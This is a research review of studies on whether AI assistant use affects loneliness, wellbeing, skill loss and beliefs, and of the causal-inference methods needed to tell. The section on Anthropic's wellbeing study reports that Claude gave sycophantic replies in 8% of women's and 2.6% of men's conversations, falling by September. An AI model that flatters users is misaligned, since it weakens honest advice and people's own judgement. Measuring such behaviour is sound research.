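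Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. If lonely people were more likely to abandon the neutral voice than to abandon typing, the remaining voice users would look less lonely even if the voice had no effect. The final groups were similar in size, each with at least 99 people, so probably no condition lost far more people than the others. But similar numbers could have left for different reasons.

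Phang and colleagues acknowledge that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear, and that people may behave unnaturally when someone else chooses their topics. For example, someone told to discuss a treasured memory for five minutes may use ChatGPT differently from someone who turns to it after an argument with her husband. The trial may therefore understate the effects of emotional use that people choose for themselves.

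Some of the exploratory results are still useful as leads. For example, people who trusted the AI more had higher emotional dependence at the end of the trial. But Fang and colleagues measured trust only after the trial, so trust may have encouraged dependence or resulted from it. These results are from the version of 25 March 2025, before the researchers added "Extended" before "Chatbot Use" in the title.

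### A trial of giving up AI

A newer trial provides the comparison with people who go without AI. In *AI Deactivation*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% said they used AI most often for productivity, rather than for company.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they started using it again (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

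This is better evidence that ordinary AI use can reduce human contact than the correlation with time in the OpenAI–MIT trial. It also suggests that a study that covers only emotional conversations could miss a cause of loneliness. If someone asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of calling their father, a classifier for emotional cues will not flag the conversation.

But the estimate for loneliness is imprecise. The p-value implies a 95% range from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect could be close to zero. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and people who expect a break to help may report feeling better. The trial tested the effect of a break on people who already used AI, which may differ from the effect of starting to use it.

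### Anthropic's wellbeing study

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) examines how people feel about their lives and how they use Claude. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It asked about life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. A version of Claude also interviewed participants, and Anthropic linked their answers to usage data from their personal accounts.

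The four measures had almost no relationship with how much time people spent using Claude, how many conversations they had, or how long they had been users. With about 2,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation further from zero than about 0.04, so the study could have detected even a weak relationship among its participants.

That doesn't rule out harm to a few people. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, reports that the heaviest 1% of users didn't have significantly lower wellbeing, but that's only about 22 of 2,192 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The average could also be near zero because AI helped some people and harmed others, as Anthropic acknowledges.

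The lack of a relationship may not contradict the OpenAI–MIT trial, in which people who used the chatbot longer had worse outcomes, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic asked about people's lives in general, whereas two of the trial's four outcomes were about unhealthy use of the chatbot. A person could feel compelled to use Claude and still be satisfied with her life. The studies also had different users. Neither study assigned people an amount of time, so neither can show whether longer use is harmful.

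How people approached AI was more clearly related to their wellbeing. Anthropic measured "intentionality" by combining several questions about whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of it. Its correlation was 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capabilities and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Even the strongest of these correlations is modest, since 0.36 means that one measure accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

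Part of the relationship may come from how people answer surveys, since someone who tends to give herself high marks will probably rate both her self-control and her life highly. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. People who know what they want may also find it easier to use AI deliberately, in which case encouraging deliberate use wouldn't necessarily make anyone happier.

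Anthropic is testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it, partly to find out whether they then use it more intentionally, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language report on the study. If the company offered the feature to a random half of users first, it could also test whether more intentional use improves wellbeing.

The linked data showed that in spring 2026 Claude gave clearly sycophantic replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. Neither logs nor a survey alone would have shown this difference, because Claude's logs don't record users' gender and few users could reliably report how often Claude had flattered them. When Anthropic counted by person and allowed for the types of conversation people had, the gap shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3. By September the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic thinks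 may partly reflect its work to make its models less sycophantic.

### The fall in self-rated capability

Between March and September, the average score for capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 among the people who answered both surveys. The other three measures didn't change significantly. Among people aged 18 to 24, the capabilities score fell by 0.27 points, three times the average fall.

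The details of this result don't fit very well with the explanation that AI is weakening people's skills. The biggest fall, of 0.12 points, was in people's agreement that they were gaining new skills and knowledge. According to Huxiu, Anthropic thinks people may have felt that they were improving more slowly, rather than getting worse. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall. Anews reports that increased use was associated with a slightly greater sense of capability, though this result was no longer significant after Anthropic's broadest statistical correction.

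September is also when many young people start a course or a new job. A 22-year-old who felt capable in her last year at university might feel much less capable in her first week at a law firm, whether or not she used Claude. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users, so it couldn't measure how much scores would have fallen anyway. It plans a study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude.

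Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, and people who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them cut back because they felt their skills were declining, the true fall may have been larger. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a larger share of them were heavy users and paying subscribers than among Claude's users generally. Diario TI adds that Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales.

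In the interviews, 535 people discussed their skills. Eighty per cent reported gaining or improving at least one skill, 29% had handed one over to AI, and 15% said that one had deteriorated. The skills that people said had deteriorated included coding, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory. A quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds reported a deterioration, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over.

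Many of the gains may also depend on AI. Anthropic judged that 69% of descriptions of new skills involved reliance on AI, compared with 39% of descriptions of improvements in existing skills. For example, someone who can now build an app with Claude may not be able to fix the app when Claude is unavailable.

People who said a skill had deteriorated didn't rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests they may count what they can do with AI as part of what they can do. If so, self-rated capability is a poor measure of dependence. For example, a tenant who can no longer spot a bad clause in a lease might honestly say she is better than ever at dealing with leases, because Claude reads them for her.

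The survey also asked about judgement more directly. In March, 74% of respondents said they relied on their own judgement when making decisions, and 90% said they knew why they held their views. Neither figure changed significantly over the six months. This is mildly reassuring, but the tenant might give the same answers, since she makes the final decision to sign.

Some changes in the answers, however, could be early signs of growing reliance. By September, people agreed less that they controlled how much they used AI and that their use was a considered choice. Both changes were statistically significant, although the overall intentionality score didn't change significantly. Before concluding that reliance is growing, Anthropic would need to see the same trend in more surveys, and preferably a weaker trend among people who use AI very little.

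### 81,000 interviews

Anthropic has also used AI interviewers on a far larger scale. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*, 22% worried about losing their autonomy or ability to make decisions, and 16% about weaker thinking skills. The report also says that the people who used AI most for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

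The large number of interviews makes these percentages precise, but the participants were all active Claude users willing to talk to an AI about AI, so they may not be typical. ThePrint points out that the interviewer was also the company's own product and that it asked about people's hopes first. The worries are hard to interpret, because a person who fears becoming dependent on AI may already rely on it too much, or may be more careful than someone who has never thought about the risk.

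## Separating the effect of AI use from the choice to use it

The causal effect of AI use on a person is the difference between how things turned out for them and how they would have turned out without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes. If a woman has talked to an assistant every night for a year, researchers can measure how lonely she is, but not how lonely she would be if she had spent those evenings differently. So they have to compare her with other people, or with herself at another time.

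Suppose researchers compare heavy and light users. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome with heavy use and *Y*(0) the same person's outcome with light use. If *E* stands for an average, the difference they observe is:

$$E[Y \mid \text{heavy}] - E[Y \mid \text{light}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{heavy}] + \left(E[Y(0) \mid \text{heavy}] - E[Y(0) \mid \text{light}]\right)$$

The first term on the right is the average effect on heavy users. The part in large brackets is selection bias, the difference that would have existed even if the heavy users had used AI lightly.

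### A large difference with no effect

Selection bias alone can produce a striking result. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI, and that 30% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
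| Share who are lonely | 43% | 16% | 20% |

Heavy users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely, although AI has not changed anyone's loneliness.

This is reverse causation, where the outcome influences AI use. It is quite plausible for loneliness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* explains that lonely people may turn to AI companions because the companions seem safe, don't judge and are always available.

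Oxford researchers who studied Claude conversations in 2026 found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, according to Anthropic. Claude may have cheered people up, or it may have matched the tone of people who were already cheerful. The topic could also explain both, since a birthday speech is a happier subject than a tax dispute.

### Confounders, drop-out and new users

If the subject of the conversation affects both Claude's warmth and the user's mood, it is a confounder. Confounders can also distort comparisons between people. Someone who moves to a new city for work may lose touch with friends and also ask an assistant many questions about things like doctors and bus routes. Researchers can adjust for the move if they know about it, but it may not appear in the conversation logs.

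Drop-out and refusal can bias even a randomised trial. METR (2026) found that more and more developers were declining to join its trial of AI coding tools because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this made it underestimate how much AI speeds people up. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. The problem would be worse in a trial of dependence on AI, because the most dependent people have the most reason to refuse.

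On Claude.ai, as on Bing Copilot, a change in the mix of users can look like a change in behaviour. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March Economic Index that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on holiday during the second sample, and a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users, so the fall in coursework doesn't necessarily mean that students had lost interest in Claude.

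### Following the same people

If researchers measure the same people repeatedly, they can check whether someone is lonelier at the times when she uses AI more. A common model gives each person a separate baseline, called a person fixed effect:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y<sub>it</sub>* is person *i*'s loneliness at time *t* and *X<sub>it</sub>* is her AI use. The fixed effect, α<sub>i</sub>, covers everything about her that stays the same, and γ<sub>t</sub> covers whatever affects everyone at time *t*, such as the season. The remaining variation is ε<sub>it</sub>, and β is the estimated effect of AI use. In the example of 1,000 people, nobody's loneliness changes, so the model would correctly find no effect.

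The model assumes that nothing else that affects loneliness changes along with AI use. A divorce between two surveys would violate this assumption if it made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to an assistant. The model also assumes that loneliness doesn't cause people to use AI more.

A panel doesn't settle the direction of cause and effect if the important measurements come from the same survey round. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Its model adjusts for earlier well-being instead of using person fixed effects. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51), but there was an indirect link through later use. People who started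 as heavy users tended to remain so, and at the second survey, heavy users had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

Chatbots taking time away from friends could explain this, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone whose best friend moved away that spring might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Also, more than 60% of the original participants didn't answer the second survey.

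Surveying people three times is better than surveying them twice, but it may still not separate the effect of AI use from the choice to use it. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a model that separates changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but it didn't converge on an estimate. The results may therefore partly reflect which students turn to chatbots for support.

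Usage records can help by showing exactly when people started using AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, linked such records to the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It followed developers as they adopted AI tools and compared them with a matched group. Autonomous coding agents brought the cumulative increase in code changes to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50%, so measuring code changes alone would have greatly overstated how much more the developers produced. Even with exact adoption dates, the comparison could overstate the effect of the agents, because a developer may adopt one just as she starts a big project, when she would have written more code anyway.

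### Bans and outages

Timing is less of a problem when users don't choose it. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access there until 28 April. Researchers can compare the change in Italy with the change in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{Italy, during}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{Italy, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{others, during}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{others, before}})$$

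If activity fell by 3% in Italy and rose by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of about 6%. The method assumes that without the ban, Italy would have followed the same trend as the other countries.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, also adjusting for public holidays and fixed differences between users. Activity in the three countries had followed similar trends before the ban. During the ban, Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. An earlier analysis found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but it covered only four days on either side of the start of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues argue that this is too short for software projects, which go through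 repeated rounds of coding, testing and feedback.

They also attribute a 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, to the return of ChatGPT. This result is harder to interpret because their model compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians could use ChatGPT in both periods.

A closer comparison group makes the assumption of similar trends easier to believe. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so news about the company should have affected both. The Italians issued fewer forecasts during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Because people can get around a ban, the researchers also used software that detects AI-written text to check that the Italian analysts were using AI less.

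None of this shows that developers or analysts had become dependent on AI. A carpenter works more slowly without a power saw even if she hasn't forgotten how to use a handsaw. To test for dependence, researchers would need to know whether people did worse without ChatGPT than they had before they first used it.

Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 outages that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted about 100 minutes on average. The paper compares trading in each five-minute interval with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, individual investors traded 5.6% fewer shares, measures of disagreement between investors rose, and share prices moved together less. The strongest pattern shared by stocks across the market accounted for 11.4% of the variation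 in their returns during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. If so, beliefs shifted across a whole market, which a trial of separate individuals could easily miss. But the evidence is indirect, because the data don't show who used ChatGPT or what they asked, and the study infers beliefs from trades. The paper also repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier, which should show no effect. Neither result was statistically significant, but the one for the number of trades came close (t = −1.64, against −2.40 for the real outages), so ordinary differences between days may explain part of the original result. The paper also cites research on the Italian ban that seems to point the other way, since the correlation across investors' holdings rose when ChatGPT was unavailable.

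Market data also can't show what people do instead of asking ChatGPT. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and follow-up interviews to study knowledge workers who went without such tools for four days. Diaries could help show whether people work a problem out themselves, ask a colleague or wait for the assistant to come back.

### Before and after a model release

AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers can compare usage before and after each release. The simplest estimate is:

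$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before}}$$

This assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, including who was using the product and for what.

METR is making a comparison of this kind with its sample of Claude Code conversations. Anthropic deliberately chose a period that included a model release, and sampled only individual users who had agreed to let it train models on their data. METR wants to know how much time each model saves:

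$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{time taken with AI}}$$

If Claude estimates that a task would take six hours without AI and the user finishes it in two, the factor is 3. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones.

Claude's estimates may be wrong, but some errors cancel out when METR compares models. If Claude overestimates the time for every task by half, the factors for the old and new models are too high by the same proportion. The errors won't cancel if people give the new model bigger jobs and Claude overestimates big jobs more. Encouragingly, METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with the known completion times from an earlier study of developers, but the correlation would be just as strong if every estimate were double the true time.

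The time taken with AI is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated working time from the messages people typed. It warned that when Claude Code starts more sessions on its own, the messages it writes can look like human ones.

When a product becomes available to everyone at once, researchers can still compare people who were more and less exposed to it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) does this for the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares university courses in which students could easily have AI do their work with courses in which they couldn't, before and after that autumn. Both groups went through the same university-wide changes. But teachers have since changed their grading and their rules on AI, perhaps more in the exposed courses, and this could hide or exaggerate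 the effect of AI.

### Trends on r/ChatGPT

A simple before-and-after comparison can make an existing trend look like an effect. If posts about loneliness were already rising every month, there would be more of them after any date a researcher picked. Researchers can avoid this with an interrupted time series, which tests whether the trend changed at the event. This relies on the assumption that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

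Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a simplified version to study 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. A language model labelled the posts by topic, and the researchers fitted a line to each topic's share of posts that could bend only at the dates of 12 major model releases:

$$\lambda(t) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \gamma_j \max(0, t - \tau_j)$$

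Here λ(*t*) is the topic's share of posts on day *t*, β<sub>0</sub> is its starting level, τ<sub>j</sub> is the date of a release and γ<sub>j</sub> is the change in slope from that date. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it began to rise more steeply on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

The timing is suggestive, but Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature in April 2024. The model allowed the trend line to bend only at release dates, so it couldn't have shown that the rise began on another day. The next release on the list was at the end of July. If a news story had increased interest in June, the model would probably still have placed the bend at one of the two releases.

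About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted on the forum before, so the trend doesn't show that existing users were becoming more attached. What people consider worth posting may also have changed. A similar forum about another chatbot would be a useful comparison, because a general rise in interest in AI companionship should appear there too.

The study makes a better case for using public posts as an early warning. Dai and colleagues show that their monitoring method could have raised an alert about therapy posts on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. They chose what to monitor with hindsight, and the alert would have depended on how the software defined the topic. With the definitions it had learned by March 2023, it would never have raised one. But a false alarm would do little harm if the company responded by running a proper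 trial.

### Randomised features inside a product

A company can run such a trial by giving a new feature to a random half of its users. Comparing everyone who was offered the feature with everyone who wasn't gives the effect of the offer. Dividing this by the difference in use between the groups gives the effect of actually using it:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{offered}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{not offered}}}{\text{share using it if offered} - \text{share using it if not offered}}$$

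This assumes that the offer changes the outcome only by getting people to use the feature. The result applies to people who use it because of the offer, not to enthusiasts who would have used it anyway.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Using an AI assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 32.3% and the length of chats by 4.2%. It had almost no effect on how many customers came back within three days. The effects of using the assistant were about four times the effects of being offered it, which implies that the offer raised use by only about 25 percentage points.

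Anthropic could investigate the Oxford finding in the same way, by making Claude slightly warmer for a random half of users. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm. Warmth had no significant effect on their overall accuracy or on whether they checked the answers. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth, so asking people why they trusted an answer would probably not have revealed the effect.

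A company shouldn't randomly give people a version of its assistant that it expects to harm them. It could instead randomise the introduction of a safeguard, such as a reminder to check important answers, and see whether people question the assistant's answers more.

### How many people a small effect requires

The effect of an assistant on any one outcome may be small compared with everything else in people's lives. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

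$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Change in an outcome that affects 10% of people | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% to about 16% | 392 |
| 0.1 | 10% to about 13% | 1,568 |
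| 0.05 | 10% to about 11.5% | 6,272 |
| 0.02 | 10% to about 10.6% | 39,200 |

An effect as small as 0.02, such as a rise in loneliness from 10% to 10.6%, would mean 5.4 million more lonely people among 900 million users. The OpenAI–MIT trial had about 330 people for each way of using ChatGPT, too few to reliably detect an effect anywhere near that small.

Low take-up greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. If an offer raises use by only 25 percentage points, as at Alibaba, an effect of 0.02 among the people it persuades averages only 0.005 across the whole group. The trial would then need about 627,000 people per group. AI companies have enough users for this, but most users won't answer a survey about their lives.

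Measuring people before the trial can reduce the number of participants needed. If their scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score cuts that number by about half, to 20,000 per group. But the researchers then have to link each person's two measurements.

### Privacy and following people over time

Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, which makes it hard to identify someone by combining the results of several studies. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users and each of two samples includes 250,000 of them. Only about 625 people would be in both samples, and the published results wouldn't show who they were. But drawing new samples also prevents researchers from following anyone from one study to the next.

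Several of these designs don't require it. To study a ban, an outage or a model release, researchers can compare fresh samples from before and after. They can also use fresh samples to study a randomised feature if the company records which version each account received. A year later, the company could draw a new sample from each group and publish only the averages. It should also publish how many accounts in each group are still active, because a feature that drives away its unhappiest users could otherwise appear to make people happier.

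Person fixed effects require linking each person's records over time, but the company doesn't have to keep the conversations. Each month, software could answer the same few questions about each person's conversations, such as how often they challenged the assistant's advice, and store only the answers, much as OpenAI did in its study of emotional use. But once the company had deleted a conversation, nobody could correct a wrong answer or ask a new question about it.

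Differential privacy could protect the published results with very little loss of accuracy. Suppose the company measures how much each of 39,200 people has changed, in standard deviations, and caps each change at 3 in either direction. At ε = 1, publishing the average change would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, even if the guarantee covered all of each person's data. Chance differences between people would cause almost 50 times as much uncertainty.

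Companies could also ask people for permission to follow them for several years. As with WildChat, those who agree may use AI differently from those who refuse. Companies could check this by comparing the volunteers with a new random sample of all users. If the volunteers sought emotional support only half as often as the sample, for example, they would probably include too few of the people most likely to become dependent.

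## Whether usage data can show epistemic dependence or belief shifts

Usage data can contain signs of epistemic dependence and belief shifts, but each sign has an innocent explanation that the data usually can't rule out. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to test what people can do without an AI assistant, or ask them what they believe, and compare the results with those of similar people who used AI differently.

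### Signs of dependence

A tenant who has stopped reading her leases because she relies on an AI would show signs of this in her conversations with it. Software could look for those signs, but a tenant with good judgement might show the same ones.

| What the log might contain | How it could indicate dependence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a verdict, such as "Is this lease fair?" | She no longer forms a view of her own | She has read the lease and wants a second opinion |
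| She accepts the answer without changing it | She doesn't check it | The answer is right, or she edits it later in another program |
| She used to ask for reasons and has stopped | She has lost the habit of checking | Newer models give their reasons unprompted |
| She brings every lease to the assistant | She can't assess one alone | She can, but finds it tedious |
| She hands over bigger tasks than before | She has given up control of the work | She has become better at giving instructions, or has less time |

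Evidence supports some of these explanations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. Handing over a lot at once can therefore be a sign of skill.

It can also be a sign of a deadline. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, had 40 experienced developers build web applications with AI tools. Half of them had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded screens and keystrokes, and software estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI:

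$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{\text{steps without AI} - \text{steps with AI}}{\text{steps without AI}}$$

If a task would take 20 steps without AI and someone finishes it in 12, the score is 0.4. The average was 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four, though the developers with less time had presumably not lost any ability. A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that people kept, didn't clearly distinguish the two groups (p = 0.07), and a chat log contains even less information than that.

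People also do much of their checking outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures how skilfully people use Claude, but only 11 of the 24 behaviours it draws on are visible in conversations, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reports that people were less likely to check for errors when Claude's output looked polished. They may have trusted the output because it looked polished, or they may be more likely to download polished documents and check them elsewhere.

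### Justified reliance

Relying on a good source is often sensible. Most people accept a pharmacist's advice on doses without checking it, and would make worse decisions if they worked out the doses themselves. Reliance becomes epistemic dependence only if it weakens a person's own judgement.

How often people accept an assistant's answers is a poor measure of epistemic dependence. Suppose two people each ask 100 questions, the assistant gets 10 wrong for each, and each person accepts 90 answers. One could reject all 10 wrong answers, while the other rejects only 1 wrong answer and 9 right ones.

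A company could better test for dependence by having a newer model find the wrong replies to old questions with checkable answers, then comparing how often people challenged the wrong replies and the right ones. If the same people challenged 30% of wrong replies one year and 10% two years later, that would be much better evidence of dependence than a rise in acceptance. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because as assistants improve, the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

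Loss of ability is harder to measure from a log, since someone who asks an AI to explain a lease may never have been able to read one. Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers in their study ten questions about how their own code worked. Higher offloading scores generally went with worse understanding, but some developers with moderate to high scores understood their code well. These developers had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

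Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't show whether use changed them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that the people who went on to use Bing Copilot most already behaved differently from light users in their earliest conversations. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals over six months. If heavy users ask for more verdicts, they may have done so from the start. The study didn't measure whether people checked answers, so its finding that habits are stable doesn't rule out growing dependence.

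### Control over consequential work

Shao and colleagues, the Stanford group, examined how people divide work with Claude in 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Among conversations with a definite task, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, such as a regulatory filing. About a third of conversations had no definite task, so consequential or high-stakes work made up about 37% of all conversations, rather than the "over half" in Anthropic's summary. The bar for "consequential" is fairly low, since a client email that needs careful wording can meet it.

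In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. Claude worked largely alone in 18%. It did so in 59% of conversations about making presentations but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance.

The medical figure illustrates the difference between leading a conversation and exercising judgement. Someone might describe a rash, answer Claude's questions, and do whatever it recommends. She would probably count as leading because she chose the subject and supplied the facts, but Claude would have made the judgement.

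The researchers also classified what people did with Claude's output. Adapting it was the most common response at every level of stakes, at 46% to 60%. Using it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones, and the true figures may be lower because people can edit a text after the chat ends. This is decent evidence against the idea that most people paste Claude's output unchanged, but people can adapt a text without checking it. For example, a tenant might soften the tone of a letter to her landlord without checking its legal claim.

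Adaptation was less common in high-stakes tasks than in consequential ones (52% versus 60%), while requests for explanation were more common (21% versus 11%). Shao and colleagues interpret this in their results as a sign that people examine the output more closely, but they warn in their conclusion that it might weaken human oversight. Either could be right, because someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may be checking its advice or may be accepting its interpretation without checking.

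Nearly half of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an error, and people tried to resolve it in 79% of those. But this measure can't capture the errors that matter most for dependence, which are the ones people don't notice and so don't object to.

Claude taught people things at similar rates across 19 countries, but people in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI asked for explanations more often (r = 0.54) and used the output unchanged less often (r = −0.46). Claude may therefore strengthen people's judgement in some countries and replace it in others, though differences in jobs, education or language could also explain these correlations.

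Shao and colleagues conclude that people on the whole engage actively with AI rather than defer to it. This fairly describes the average conversation, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone is becoming dependent, because the study covers two weeks, doesn't follow individuals and doesn't test what people can do without AI. A small group of very dependent people would also barely affect the averages.

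### Signs of a belief shift

The man who comes to support nuclear power after several evenings with an assistant would leave traces too.

| What the log might contain | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| He argues against nuclear power on Monday and for it on Friday | A friend persuaded him on Wednesday, or he is preparing for a debate |
| He tells the assistant that it has a good point | He is being polite or wants to change the subject |
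| He later repeats one of the assistant's claims | He already believed it, or he read it in a newspaper |
| Many users start making the same argument | A politician made it on television |

The most useful of these signs would be a user repeating a claim they are unlikely to have found anywhere else. Assistants sometimes make distinctive mistakes. Suppose an assistant tells some users that a particular reactor closed in 2019, when it is still running. Other users who ask the same question get the right answer, because replies vary partly at random. If the first group later mentions the closure as a fact much more often than the second, the assistant is the likely cause.

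A company would have to link conversations over time to do this, and check that the assistant hadn't itself reintroduced the error. The result would show that people absorb facts from an assistant, but not that they had changed their minds about nuclear power.

### The lock-in study

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for changes across a whole population of users. They suspect that AI models learn people's opinions, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. This loop would make people more confident in popular views, including false ones, and other views would gradually disappear.

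They first showed mathematically how this could happen. In their model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes measurements and consults the AI, which has learned from everyone. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it partly reflects their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. The group settles on a false answer if

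$$(N - 1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

where *N* − 1 is the number of people, λ<sub>1</sub> is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ<sub>2</sub> is how much weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1.

A simulation had a similar result. One hundred copies of a language model, each playing a person with an opinion, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. They converged on extreme views. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people can check facts and talk to one another. The earlier model and this simulation make lock-in plausible, but they don't show that it is happening.

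To look for it in real conversations, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in WildChat users' messages. Software extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis used the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity was:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\left(\text{average of } T/B\right)}{\log T}$$

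*T* is the number of concepts in the tree. *B* is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from the messages. If the tree has a million concepts and every such branch has 1,000, *D* is 0.5. *D* is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. If 999 pairs in 1,000 were completely unrelated and one pair was identical, *D* would also be about 0.5. A few people who repeatedly send nearly the same request could therefore lower the score a lot. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose opening words matched those of more than 75 others, but conversations from somebody who reused a prompt 50 times could remain in the data.

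They then tested whether the trend in diversity bent on the dates when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. At the last switch, however, four of the six measures of diversity showed no significant fall. Over the longer term, moral, political and religious ideas became less varied in GPT-4 conversations but more varied in GPT-3.5 ones.

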